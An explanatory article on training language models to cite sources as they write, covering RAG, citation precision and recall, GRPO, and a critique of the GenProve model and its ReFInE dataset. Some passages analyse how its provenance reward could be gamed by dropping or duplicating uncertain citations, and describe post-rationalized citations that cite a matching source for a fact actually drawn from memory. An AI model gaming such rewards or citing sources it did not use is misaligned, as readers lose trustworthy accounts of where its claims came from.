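# Training language models to give verifiable provenance as they generate

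## What it means for a language model to show its sources

Provenance, for text written by a language model, is a record of which source text each statement is based on. Fuller records also show how the statement draws on that source. Footnotes serve this purpose in scholarly books, but readers of machine-written answers need it more, because language models produce false statements (usually called hallucinations) as fluently as true ones. The two main ways to provide provenance are to train or instruct the model to name its evidence as it writes, or to let it answer freely and have a second process find or check sources afterwards.

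### How a model writes, and where its facts come from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the tokens so far; the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard formula, in which the probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

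P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

A language model generates the tokens of a citation marker by the same computation that produces a date or an adjective, without looking up the document number. Models sometimes produce markers for documents that do not exist. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *C2-Cite*, suspect that pre-training causes this, because a bracketed number in ordinary web text is a generic placeholder with no fixed tie to any one source.

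The facts in a language model's output come from two sources. One is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, which hold a good deal of factual knowledge but no readable record of where any of it came from. The other is text supplied along with the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) combined the two in a system that searched an index of 21 million hundred-word chunks of Wikipedia, added the best matches to the question, and had the model write its answer from the combined text. This is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and the name now covers almost any system that fetches documents for a question and gives them to the model to answer from.

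RAG gives the model sources, but it does not make the model cite them or stop it from drawing on what its weights encode. On one standard set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their system still answered 11.8% correctly in the cases where no retrieved document contained the right answer. They counted this as an advantage over systems that can only copy a span of text, which would have scored zero. It is awkward for provenance, because the system had no retrieved document containing those answers to cite.

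### One answer, cited in two ways

Suppose a RAG system has fetched two documents. Document 1 comes from a guidebook: "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. It stood at the entrance to that year's World's Fair." Document 2 is an invented notice from the management: "The east staircase closes for painting from 3 to 14 May. The lifts run as usual." A visitor asks when the tower opened and whether the east staircase is open on 10 May.

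In generation-time citation, the model writes the answer and the markers in a single pass:

> The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 (document 1, sentence 1). You cannot climb the east stairs on 10 May (document 2, sentence 1).

The model finishes the first sentence before it begins the first marker, so the marker cannot affect that sentence. It can affect the second sentence, because the model writes that one from text that now includes the marker. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) describes these citation choices as local, meaning that the model makes each one from the retrieved evidence and whatever it has written so far. Some systems also have the model label how each sentence uses its source. The sentence about the stairs would count as an inference, since the notice gives a range of dates and the reader has to see that 10 May falls inside it.

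In post-hoc citation, the model first writes the two sentences without citations. A second step then compares each sentence in the complete draft with the candidate documents and attaches the best match. That step might be a search program, a classifier or another call to the same model. The result may well be exactly the answer printed above. But if the model drafted its answer without seeing the notice, it could easily have written that the stairs were open, which document 2 contradicts. Some post-hoc systems would then rewrite the sentence, while others only attach citations.

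### Correct citations and faithful ones

Citation correctness means that the cited text supports the statement. It depends only on those two texts, so anyone who has both can judge it without access to the model.

A citation is faithful if the cited text supports the statement and also causally influenced it. Comparing the two texts is not enough to check the second condition, which depends on how the model came to write the statement.

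The distinction between correct and faithful citations comes from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines a citation as faithful if the model received the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement.

Both citations in the Eiffel Tower answer are correct, but we can't tell whether the first is faithful. The year 1889 appears on many web pages, and a current model will produce it without any documents. The model may have taken the date from document 1, or it may have written the date from its weights and then cited a passage that happened to match. Wallat and colleagues call the latter post-rationalization and point out that the two cases can yield identical output. The closure in the second sentence is invented and appears in no training data, so the model must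 have used document 2 unless it guessed correctly.

Researchers have to intervene to tell the cases apart, for instance by changing a document and checking whether the answer changes. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that roughly one in seven citations was unfaithful in answers to questions based on Wikipedia.

A citation can be correct and faithful even if the claim it supports is false. If the guidebook had misprinted the date as 1899 and the model had copied it, the citation would still be correct and faithful, but the visitor would have the wrong year. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) separates attribution from truth in its test. A sentence s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary listener would agree with the statement "According to P, s". The paper leaves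 the quality of the source to other measures.

"Verifiable" has a modest meaning in this setting. A verifiable answer gives a checker something definite to check, such as this sentence against that one. Nobody need have checked it, and a check may well show the citation to be wrong. How definite the pointer is makes a practical difference, since a marker that leads to a forty-page report leaves most of the work to the reader. (The phrase "verifiable rewards", common in writing on model training, refers to something else: scores that a program can compute automatically, for example by comparing an answer in mathematics with the known solution.)

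### Counting right and wrong citations

Citation precision is the share of the given citations that are right. Citation recall is the share of the needed citations that the answer gives. Say an expert has listed four citations that an answer needs, and the model gives three, two of them on the list. Precision is 2/3, or 0.67, and recall is 2/4, or 0.50. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 / (0.67 + 0.50) ≈ 0.57

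The harmonic mean of precision and recall, F1, is closer to the lower of the two than the plain average is. A model that gives only one of the four citations, and gets it right, has perfect precision but a recall of 0.25. The plain average is 0.63, while F1 is 0.40. Saxena and colleagues score citations against reference lists in this way. Confusingly, they call the harmonic mean "citation correctness", so their figure for correctness falls when a model leaves out citations, even if every source it does cite supports the claim.

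Expert lists are expensive and do not exist for most questions. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) instead uses an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another. The paper's benchmark, ALCE, defines recall as the share of sentences that their cited passages, joined together, fully support. Precision is the share of citations that belong to a fully supported sentence and whose passage either supports that sentence alone or is needed for the cited passages to support it together.

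If the sentence about the stairs in the earlier Eiffel Tower answer cites the guidebook as well as the notice, both sentences still have full support and recall is 1. But the guidebook has nothing on the staircase, and the notice is enough on its own, so one of the three citations is irrelevant. Precision drops to 0.67 and F1 to 0.80.

Papers therefore use "recall" for two measurements. One is the share of the citations an expert would want that the model gives, and the other is the share of the model's sentences that its citations support, so a recall of 70% in one paper may not be comparable to 70% in another.

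The entailment model also makes mistakes. Gao and colleagues found that it agreed with human judgements 85.1% of the time on citation recall and 77.6% on citation precision. It has no category for partial support, which human raters credit, and this lowers its precision scores. Later work has tried large language models as judges instead of the classifier, and has split sentences into single claims before scoring them. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) surveys these refinements.

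### How training enters

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further to reproduce example answers. Here the examples already contain the right markers, and training adjusts the weights to make each token of the example more probable given the tokens before it. SFT is good at teaching a format, but it has a weakness for citation because markers make up only a handful of tokens in a long answer, and the standard training objective gives a document number no more weight than an adjective.

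Reinforcement learning trains a model on whole answers that it writes itself. A scoring rule gives each answer a number, called the reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. The scoring rule can be anything a program can compute, including citation F1.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, is one way to do this. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training compares each answer's reward r with those of its group:

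advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers earn rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.28. The first answer gets an advantage of +1.4, the last gets −1.4, and the middle two get zero. Training then raises the probability of the first answer and lowers that of the last, while limiting how much the model can change in one update. Older methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization train a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory.

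As Lambert explains, GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a wrong citation marker in an otherwise good answer is reinforced as much as the rest. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from comparing them. A model that cannot yet write a well-formed marker will score zero on citations every time, which is a good reason to run SFT first.

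### From an attribution standard to trained citation

When Lewis and colleagues introduced RAG in 2020, they listed provenance among the open problems. The following year, Rashkin and colleagues published Attributable to Identified Sources, a test that gave human raters a common standard for judging attribution. In 2023, Gao and colleagues automated the scoring with ALCE, which uses 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. On one dataset, made up mostly of how and why questions from an online forum, citations failed to fully support about half the answers from the ChatGPT and GPT-4 of that time. Gao and colleagues relied on prompting alone because they had no examples with citations to train on. Within a year, others were training models for the task, as in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) and *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations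 for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024). In 2026, Yu and colleagues redesigned citation markers so that each one carries a numerical summary of the document it points to. In *GenProve* (2026), Wei, Wang and colleagues used SFT and then GRPO to train a model to attach provenance triples to each sentence of its answer. Each triple consists of a document number, a sentence number and a relation type.

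Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers from this literature, 96 of them from 2024 alone. They first separate parametric approaches, which try to attribute statements to knowledge in the weights (25 papers), from non-parametric ones, which use external text (126; some papers do both). The non-parametric group they divide by when the evidence arrives:

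| Class | When the evidence arrives | Share of non-parametric work |
|---|---|---|
| Post-retrieval | A search runs before the model writes | 58% |
| In-context | The user supplies the documents in the prompt | 20% |
| Post-generation | A search runs after the model has drafted an answer | 18% |
| In-generation | The model calls for searches while writing | 4% |

These classes are independent of the choice between generation-time and post-hoc citation. "In-generation" refers to when the system searches, not when it cites. Both versions of the Eiffel Tower system were post-retrieval, because the model had the documents before it began writing. The versions differed only in when the citations were added.

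Schreieder and colleagues found that 45% of these papers used some form of training and 78% used prompting, with considerable overlap. Researchers who trained models used supervised fine-tuning more often than reinforcement learning. Most of the systems cite whole documents (43% of the papers) or paragraphs (40%) rather than single sentences (12%). The literature search dates from February 2025, so the counts leave out nearly two years of work, though finer-grained citation was already growing faster.

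## The case for writing provenance during generation

Wei and colleagues argue that citing whole documents leaves readers guessing. A reader cannot tell which sentence supports a claim, or whether the model copied that sentence, condensed it or reasoned from it. GenProve is meant to record both facts for every sentence as the model writes. The argument for it comes down to four premises:

1. Readers need the exact supporting sentence, not a list of documents.
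2. Readers also need to know how the model used that sentence.
3. The model that writes the answer is best placed to record both, while it writes.
4. Training can make it do so reliably.

All four are empirical claims, although what readers "need" also depends on why they are reading. Researchers directly dispute two of them: that a single sentence is the right unit of evidence, and that the model writing the text should be the one to record its sources.

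The idea that a precise pointer saves work is older than GenProve. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model, to follow its answer with a verbatim quote from a web page. They chose quotes over links to whole pages so that people could judge faster whether the source supported the answer.

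However, models seem to cite worse when they have to cite single sentences. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same long documents, cut into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. They compared statements that cited about the same total amount of text. Citation F1 usually peaked with chunks of four to eight sentences. When Llama-70B cited 8 to 15 sentences for a statement, its F1 was 0.37 with single-sentence chunks and 0.67 with eight-sentence chunks. With single-sentence chunks, models in this range cited about nine separate sentences per statement, and fewer than four in ten were relevant.

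This weakens the premise but does not refute it. Wang and colleagues counted a chunk as correct if anything in it was relevant, which is an easier test for eight sentences than for one. They respond that recall, which they scored on all the cited text together, usually fell with the longest chunks. That suggests very long chunks do harm, but it leaves open how much of the gain from one sentence to eight comes from the easier test. Their main comparison also leaves out statements that cite only one sentence, the case advocates of sentence-level citation have in mind. They also prompted their models, whereas GenProve trains a model for the task. They did not measure how long people take to check each kind of citation, and they call that trade-off an open question.

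On the second premise, Wei and colleagues call knowing how a model used its evidence "as important as knowing which document it used". Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) offer some support in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, where people took over 40% longer to check paraphrased answers than quoted ones. But the study compared different kinds of text rather than the same text with and without a label, so it doesn't show whether a label would reduce the work of checking.

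Wei and colleagues mostly assume that the writing model is the best one to record its sources. The intuition is that a later process has only the finished sentence and must reconstruct where it came from. But generation-time citations also come after the statements they support, as in the Eiffel Tower answer. Menick and colleagues write this order as a formula for GopherCite, with c standing for the retrieved text:

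P(answer, evidence | question, c) = P(answer | question, c) × P(evidence | answer, question, c)

GenProve follows the same order, one sentence at a time. Menick and colleagues say their method does not guarantee that the evidence is the reason for the claim.

When a model cites as it writes, it can draw on its own internal computation, which an outside checker usually lacks, but it is doubtful that the model does so. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B's decision to cite relies heavily on shallow cues, such as a name that occurs in both the question and the document, and can run in parallel with answering. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) found that between 1.2% and 15.7% of citable claims came from memory, depending on the model, and that the larger models cited these about as often as claims taken from the documents.

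Training teaches the format. GopherCite needed only 60 steps of supervised fine-tuning to produce exact quotes about 75% of the time, and software can guarantee exact quotes by allowing only text that occurs in the source. Choosing the right source and label is harder. GenProve recovers about half of the reference triples, more than any of the 14 models Wei and colleagues compared it with, but far too few to be reliable.

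### Three relation types and three checks

Each relation type calls for a different kind of check:

| Relation type | What the model did | What the reader checks |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Copied wording from the source | Whether the wording matches, and means the same in its original context |
| Compression | Condensed the content of one or more source sentences | Whether the content matches, with no important qualification missing |
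| Inference | Drew a conclusion that the source supports but does not state | Whether the conclusion follows |

In the Eiffel Tower example, "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889" is a quotation from the guidebook. "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 at the entrance to the World's Fair" compresses the guidebook's two sentences into one. "The stairs close in May" would be a bad compression of the management's notice, because it drops the dates and the word "east". "You cannot climb the east stairs on 10 May" is an inference.

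Worledge and colleagues express similar distinctions in logical terms. Let Q be the cited source text and u the sentence in the answer. A quoted sentence contains the words of Q. In a paraphrase, Q and u imply each other (Q ⇔ u), so the sentence neither adds nor loses information. Q also implies what they call an entailed sentence (Q ⇒ u), but u may contain less information than Q.

A sound compression and a strict inference are both entailed in this sense. They differ in how much reasoning the reader needs to get from Q to u. This scheme defines paraphrase separately, but GenProve has no label for it.

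### Where the labels blur

Suppose the guidebook contains "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889" and the model writes "The Eiffel Tower welcomed its first visitors in 1889". Wei and colleagues define quotation in one appendix as copying or closely paraphrasing the source's wording, so the model's sentence counts as a quotation. But it doesn't count under their annotator rules in the next appendix, which allow only minor grammatical changes, such as to tense or word order.

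No other label seems to fit the sentence. It is longer than its source, so it is hardly a compression, and it takes almost no reasoning. Under the strict definition, a close paraphrase of one short sentence has no obvious label. Wei and colleagues' prompts fall somewhere in between, with the annotation prompt allowing "slight edits" and the prompt for generating answers allowing "small rewrites".

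The opening example in *GenProve* follows the loose definition. In the source, Henry VIII seeks "to annul his marriage" because Catherine of Aragon "did not produce a male heir". In the answer, he attempts "to end his marriage due to the absence of a male heir". The label is quotation, although the two sentences share little beyond "his marriage" and "male heir", so a reader who compares the wording will think the label is wrong. Comparing the content is more useful, because it shows that the answer replaces "annul" with the vaguer "end". Where the boundary for quotation is drawn also affects scores, since a triple counts as correct only if its label matches the reference.

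A sum of two figures raises a different problem. Suppose one document lists 4,000 visitors using the stairs on a Saturday, another lists 9,000 using the lifts, and the model answers that 13,000 people visited. The answer does more than compress the documents, because neither contains the number 13,000, and a reader who searches for it will find nothing. The reader has to redo the addition and decide whether the figures should be added at all. The total may be wrong, because anyone who used both the stairs and a lift would be counted twice.

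Inference is therefore the better label, and Wei and colleagues list combining facts across documents among the inferences they accept. But the label does not show which operation the model performed. The reader has to work out that the model added the two figures, and that the total is correct only if those figures don't overlap.

GenProve can also attach several triples to one sentence, each with its own label. "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, and you cannot climb the east stairs on 10 May" would carry two:

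- document 1, sentence 1, quotation
- document 2, sentence 1, inference

Both labels are correct, but they are attached to the whole sentence, so the reader has to work out which half each one describes. That is easy here but gets harder when copied and inferred material are interwoven.

A single source can cause the same difficulty. In "The east staircase closes for painting from 3 to 14 May, so you cannot climb it on 10 May", the model copies the first half from a notice and infers the second half from it. Wei and colleagues allow different labels for different source sentences but give no rule for an answer that both quotes a source sentence and reasons from it. Labelling the whole answer a quotation would hide the inference, which most needs checking.

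### TROVE and the origin of the labels

The three labels come from *TROVE* by Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), which sets a post-hoc task. Given a finished text and its source documents, a system must find the source sentences for each sentence of the text and label each link as quotation, compression, inference or "others".

Zhu and colleagues took their texts from three public collections in English and Chinese, which include news and meeting summaries and answers to questions. Three search methods each returned ten candidate sources for every sentence, and the researchers kept those that at least two methods had found. GPT-4o chose among these and labelled them. Eight graduate students then spent about 510 hours reviewing its choices for 5,199 sentences and searching the documents for sources it had missed.

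To see how far the annotators agreed, Zhu and colleagues gave 10% of the examples to different annotators and computed Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If annotators would agree 40% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agreed 70% of the time. Zhu and colleagues report kappa separately for each language and for texts with one or several source documents. Kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.74 for the choice of source sentences, and from 0.49 to 0.62 for the relation type.

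Zhu and colleagues conclude that the annotation is reliable, but that seems too strong for the relation types. Both kinds of agreement were lowest for English texts with several source documents, the setting GenProve works in. The annotators also reviewed GPT-4o's suggestions instead of labeling from scratch, which probably raised their agreement.

Unclear definitions may explain some of the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues class paraphrase as compression in their main text but as quotation in their annotation manual, so GenProve's trouble with paraphrase began with these definitions. In the manual, they also count a sentence that adds new details to its source as an inference. Wei and colleagues are stricter, rejecting content that the sources do not imply, though they accept commonsense conclusions that "extend" the evidence. GPT-4o also had trouble separating inference from compression.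 Even with a short list of candidate sources, it labelled 311 of 672 inferences as compression and only 299 correctly.

Those short lists made a large difference to some models. Zhu and colleagues tested each model on the full documents and again on the candidates from the search methods. With the candidates, Gemini 1.5 Pro's overall score, which is the average of its scores for finding the sources and labelling them, rose from 9.61 to 51.18 out of 100. Its F1 for finding the sources, averaged over sentences, rose from 13.10 to 64.94.

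GPT-4o gained much less, from 44.92 to 48.97 overall, so the size of Gemini's gain mostly reflects how badly Gemini did with the full documents. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle long texts better. The test may also favour retrieval a little, because similar searches supplied the candidates for annotation.

The scores show how hard it can be to reconstruct a text's sources afterwards, which is part of the case for recording them during writing. They cannot show that the writer would have identified the sources more accurately, because the texts came from existing datasets and no model recorded its sources while writing them. GenProve also has much less text to search. Its documents average four or five sentences each, while TROVE's English examples with several documents average 328 source sentences in total.

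### The label that GenProve dropped

TROVE's "others" label covers sentences that contradict or negate their source. Wei and colleagues left it out because it was rare and because it was a catch-all with no clear meaning, which makes it a poor target for training. GPT-4o's results contain only 28 cases, of which it identified 7. A label that meant only "contradicts" would be clearer, but a few dozen examples would be too few to train on.

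Without such a label, every triple presents its source as support. Suppose a third document dates the opening of the Eiffel Tower to 1887. The model can write that the tower opened in 1889 and cite the guidebook, but it can't use a triple to record that the third document disagrees. It could still report the disagreement in the answer by adding "Another source gives 1887" and citing document 3 for that sentence. If it doesn't, a reader can follow every link in the answer and find nothing wrong. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that plausible, correctly typed provenance may still omit counter-evidence.

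There is also no label for a factual sentence without a source. Wei and colleagues discarded training examples in which such a sentence lacked a provenance tag, so the training data contains no facts that the model could learn to mark as coming from its weights. This training encourages the model to attach a triple even when a fact has no source. TROVE would not have filled this gap, since Zhu and colleagues note that their data contains no hallucinated text.

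Wei and colleagues also had experts remove answers that contradict their sources, but they missed at least one, which the paper uses as its example of inference. The question is who has scored the most hat-tricks in the Premier League, and the reference answer lists five footballers with eleven each. In the two source sentences it cites, Alan Shearer and Sergio Agüero have eleven each, Robbie Fowler has nine, and Thierry Henry and Michael Owen have eight each. Both links are labelled "inference".

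## GenProve: training a model to label how it uses evidence

The hat-trick answer comes from ReFInE, the dataset that Wei and colleagues built to train and test GenProve. This training requires complete answers in which every sentence already has its triples. Most earlier datasets had citations but no relation types, and TROVE was built for tracing finished texts.

### Building the dataset

GenProve started with synthetic questions and answers from *Genie* (Yehudai, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024). *Genie* prompted a language model to write a question and a long answer from passages of text, then used an entailment model to filter out answers that the passages did not seem to support. Some unsupported answers still got through. Human raters checked samples from two of the resulting datasets and judged 76% of the answers in one and 88% in the other to be faithful to the passages.

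Wei and colleagues added provenance to this material in three stages:

1. They split each answer and its documents into sentences, and gave every source sentence a document number and a sentence number.
2. GPT-4o took the answer sentences one at a time and proposed triples for each. Three annotators then removed or repaired faulty examples, such as answers that broke off halfway and tags that pointed to a sentence number the document didn't have.
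3. They put the sentences back in order with their tags. Three experts checked whether the cited sentences fully supported each answer sentence and whether the labels were right, and they revised or discarded whatever failed.

A tag appears in square brackets after the sentence and consists of the word PROVE and a list of triples. Documents and sentences are numbered from zero, so in the Eiffel Tower example the guidebook would be document 0 and its first sentence would be sentence 0. The tag after "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889" would contain ("0", "0", "Quotation"). When a sentence has several sources, one tag holds all their triples. An average answer has about four tags with two triples in each.

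The links in ReFInE are post-hoc citations. One model wrote the answers, and GPT-4o then identified which source sentences supported them. GenProve learns to write the tags that such an annotator would add, but in the same pass as the answer. Experts checked GPT-4o's tags, so they are fairly good evidence that a source supports a sentence. But nobody recorded which passages the first model drew on, so the data doesn't distinguish sources the model used from sources that merely support the answer.

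The size of ReFInE is unclear. Wei and colleagues report 12,540 "instances" for supervised fine-tuning, 5,256 for GRPO and 4,838 for testing, a total of 22,634. But their corpus statistics list 11,467 tags at an average of 3.96 per answer, which implies about 2,900 answers. The same statistics list 22,138 triples, so the "instances" are probably triples, though the two totals differ by about 500.

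The test results support the same conclusion. GenProve's output had a valid format 99.85% of the time, which no whole number of answers out of 4,838 can produce. 657 out of 658 does, and all the other format scores in the paper also fit 658. The paper also once calls the dataset "PROVE-ASQA", and the part of the *Genie* data with that name, modelled on a set of ambiguous questions called ASQA, has only 6,140 examples. If the test set does have 658 answers, supervised fine-tuning used roughly 1,650 and GRPO about 700. These numbers are small, which limits how much can be concluded from a difference of one point.

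### Supervised fine-tuning

GenProve starts from Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts all of them to minimise the loss

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log p_θ(Aᵢ | Qᵢ, Dᵢ)

Here θ is the set of model weights, Qᵢ and Dᵢ are the question and documents of example i, and Aᵢ is the reference answer with its tags. Provenance is a small part of this loss. The average answer has 94 words of prose and 7.64 triples. Each triple involves three choices (document, sentence and label), so roughly 23 tokens determine whether the provenance is right, compared with well over a hundred tokens of prose.

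Wei and colleagues describe this step as a warm-up for reinforcement learning, which is meant to make the tags accurate.

### The two rewards

The second step is GRPO, in which each answer's reward is a weighted sum:

R = α × R_sim + β × R_prov

R_sim is the content reward and R_prov the provenance reward. Wei and colleagues do not give α. Their settings include β = 0.02, but β is also the standard symbol in GRPO for the weight of a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, as in *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement-learning techniques for reasoning. The 0.02 is probably that penalty weight, because removing the provenance reward changes GenProve's results drastically, and removing a reward with so small a weight would hardly change them. In that case, neither reward weight is public.

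For the content reward, an encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the cosine between two lists measures how similar the sentences are in meaning. Each generated sentence t goes with the most similar reference sentence t*:

r(t) = ROUGE-L(t, t*) if cos(t, t*) ≥ 0.45, and 0 otherwise

R_sim = (1/n) × Σ r(tⱼ), over the n generated sentences

ROUGE-L measures overlap in wording by finding the longest series of words that occurs in both sentences in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score is usually an F1, the harmonic mean of that series' share of each sentence. If the reference is "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889", the paraphrase "The Eiffel Tower welcomed its first visitors in 1889" has five of the six reference words in order but is nine words long, so it scores 2 × 5 / (6 + 9) = 0.67. The false sentence "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899" also has five of them but is only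 six words long, so it scores higher, at 2 × 5 / (6 + 6) = 0.83.

The provenance reward starts from the reference. For each reference sentence k, the program finds the most similar generated sentence and computes F1ₖ, the F1 of its triples against the reference triples. The reward is the average:

R_prov = (1/M) × Σ F1ₖ, over the M reference sentences

F1ₖ counts as zero if the cosine between the two sentences is below 0.50. A triple has to match in all three parts. Suppose the reference for a sentence is

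- (0, 1, Quotation)
- (1, 2, Compression)

and the model writes

- (0, 1, Quotation)
- (1, 2, Inference)

The model has found both source sentences, but only one triple matches. Precision and recall are both 1/2, so F1 is 0.5.

Leaving out the second triple would have raised F1 to 0.67, with precision 1 and recall 1/2. A model that is unsure of a label therefore scores higher on average by dropping the citation, unless the label has more than a one in three chance of being right. Citing the sentence twice, once as compression and once as inference, would score higher still. Two of the three triples would match, for an F1 of 0.8, and a single guess beats that on average only if it is right more than 60% of the time. Nothing in the formula prevents this, but the prompt instructs the model to give one relation per citation, and Wei and colleagues do not report that GenProve cites sentences twice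 in this way.

### What the rewards miss

Wei and colleagues write that their objective penalises hallucinations in which the cited evidence does not support the claim, but it does so only indirectly. The provenance reward compares tags with an annotation, and training never tests whether a cited sentence supports the sentence that cites it. This makes little difference if the annotation is complete and correct, but the model gets no reward for valid evidence that the annotators left out.

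Such gaps are likely when retrieved documents repeat each other. In one of the paper's examples, the sentence "Stanley Matthews of Blackpool was the inaugural winner of the Ballon d'Or" appears in two of the documents. If an annotator lists one copy and the model cites the other, the model scores zero even though its citation is correct.

Errors in the reference answers are worse, because training rewards the model for repeating them. A correct answer to the hat-trick question would name Shearer and Agüero and cite the sentence about them, most likely as a quotation or compression. Its provenance reward would be zero, since the reference's two triples are both labelled as inference. An answer with the false figures and the same two triples would earn full marks.

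Each reward penalizes some errors that the other misses. The content reward averages over the sentences the model wrote, so leaving a sentence out doesn't lower it. The provenance reward averages over the reference sentences, so it falls when one of them has no counterpart in the output. A superfluous sentence with an invented tag usually leaves the provenance reward unchanged but lowers the content reward.

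The two rewards can score an answer that omits a fact the same as one that includes it but mislabels a citation. Suppose the reference answer has the two Eiffel Tower sentences, with a quotation tag on the first and an inference tag on the second. One answer reproduces both sentences and cites the right sources, but labels the second citation as compression. Another gives only the opening date and leaves out the closed staircase. Both get a content reward of 1 and a provenance reward of 0.5, so GRPO doesn't favor the first answer, even though only that one would save the visitor a wasted trip.

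### Results

Wei and colleagues compared GenProve with 14 other models prompted with instructions and one worked example. GenProve reached a provenance F1 of 51.21, with precision of 54.96 and recall of 51.26. (F1 can fall below both because it is an average of the F1 scores for each sentence.) The best of the prompted models, GLM-4.5, scored 44.55, although it has 355 billion parameters. A language model and three human experts also rated the provenance from 0 to 5, with the experts rating it for 200 of the test questions.

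| Model | Provenance F1 | Provenance, model as judge | Provenance, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 51.21 | 3.42 | 3.83 |
| GLM-4.5 | 44.55 | 3.02 | 2.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.92 | 3.02 | 3.23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.53 | 2.67 | 2.63 |
| GPT-5 | 17.88 | 2.34 | 3.17 |

GenProve leads on all three measures, but by very different margins. By exact matching, GPT-5 comes twelfth of the 15 models, with an F1 of 17.88 against GenProve's 51.21. Human raters gave GPT-5's provenance 3.17 and GenProve's 3.83, and GPT-5 comes second on their overall average. Presumably many of GPT-5's citations were reasonable but differed from the annotation in sentence or label, so F1 can't be read as the share of a model's citations that were good. The paper doesn't report how a careful person would score against the same annotation, which would help in interpreting these scores, or how often the experts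 agreed. The TROVE annotators agreed only moderately on similar labels.

The judge model is supposed to make up for the strictness of exact matching. Its scores correlate with the human scores at 0.94 across the 15 models, which Wei and colleagues take as validation. Much of that correlation comes from the extremes, since the judge and the human raters agree that two old models are very poor and that GenProve is good. Among the nine prompted models that the judge scored 2 or higher on average, the published judge and human scores correlate at about 0.4. The judge can therefore tell very poor systems from good ones, but it is not much use for ranking the competitive ones.

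GenProve scores highest on the measures of overlap with the reference answers, as expected after training on answers from the same collection. When the judge ignored the tags and rated only the text, GenProve got 3.98, slightly below the untrained Qwen3-8B (4.02) and well below GLM-4.5 (4.29). Human raters gave GenProve 4.29, second to Gemini 2.5 Pro. So the training did not make the prose much worse, but there is little sign that it improved it.

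### Quotation, compression and inference

GenProve's F1 is 65.3 for quotation, 25.8 for compression and 29.4 for inference. Wei and colleagues conclude that there is a "reasoning gap", with models doing well at quotation and struggling with inference. Nearly every model does score much lower on compression and inference than on quotation. But by exact matching, eight of the 15 models, including GenProve, score higher on inference than on compression, so inference is not generally the hardest type.

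Human raters scored GenProve lowest on inference, giving it 4.16 for quotation, 2.57 for compression and 1.94 for inference, and the judge's scores fall in the same order. In these ratings, a type scores zero if it occurs in the reference but the model never uses it, however good the citations are. A model that found the right sentences but labelled every inference as compression would therefore score zero for inference.

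It is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from reasoning. To get an inference triple right, a model has to find the right sentences and then choose a label that people often dispute. Quotation is also the most common label in ReFInE, so a model that favours it will score well on quotation and badly on the other two types. A score for finding the right sentences regardless of label would separate the two difficulties, but Wei and colleagues do not report one.

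The paper reports that F1 rises to 92.43 when only the cited documents are scored, without sentence numbers or labels. GenProve therefore rarely picks the wrong document, and it loses most of its points on the choice of sentence or label. Choosing documents is also a much easier task. The examples in the paper mostly have three documents, and a system that cited all three whenever the reference cited two would already reach an F1 of 80.

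The 92.43 isn't comparable with the scores of earlier citation systems that Wei and colleagues set beside it, so it doesn't support their claim of a gain over the previous state of the art. The best of those earlier scores, 81.10, is the one *GERE* (2022) gives for retrieving documents to verify factual claims, which is a different task. The rows for two other systems exactly repeat figures from *VeriCite* (2025) and *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024). The *VeriCite* figures come from answering ASQA questions using five retrieved passages each. Nobody seems to have run these systems on ReFInE.

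### What each part of the training contributed

Wei and colleagues also trained versions of GenProve without GRPO or without one of the rewards. The first row of this table is Qwen3-8B with a prompt and no training:

| Version | Provenance F1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU | METEOR | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.53 | 51.80 | 35.56 | 55.38 | 2.25 |
| SFT | 50.48 | 56.08 | 41.82 | 59.96 | 2.62 |
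| SFT, then GRPO with both rewards | 51.21 | 57.25 | 42.22 | 59.39 | 3.14 |
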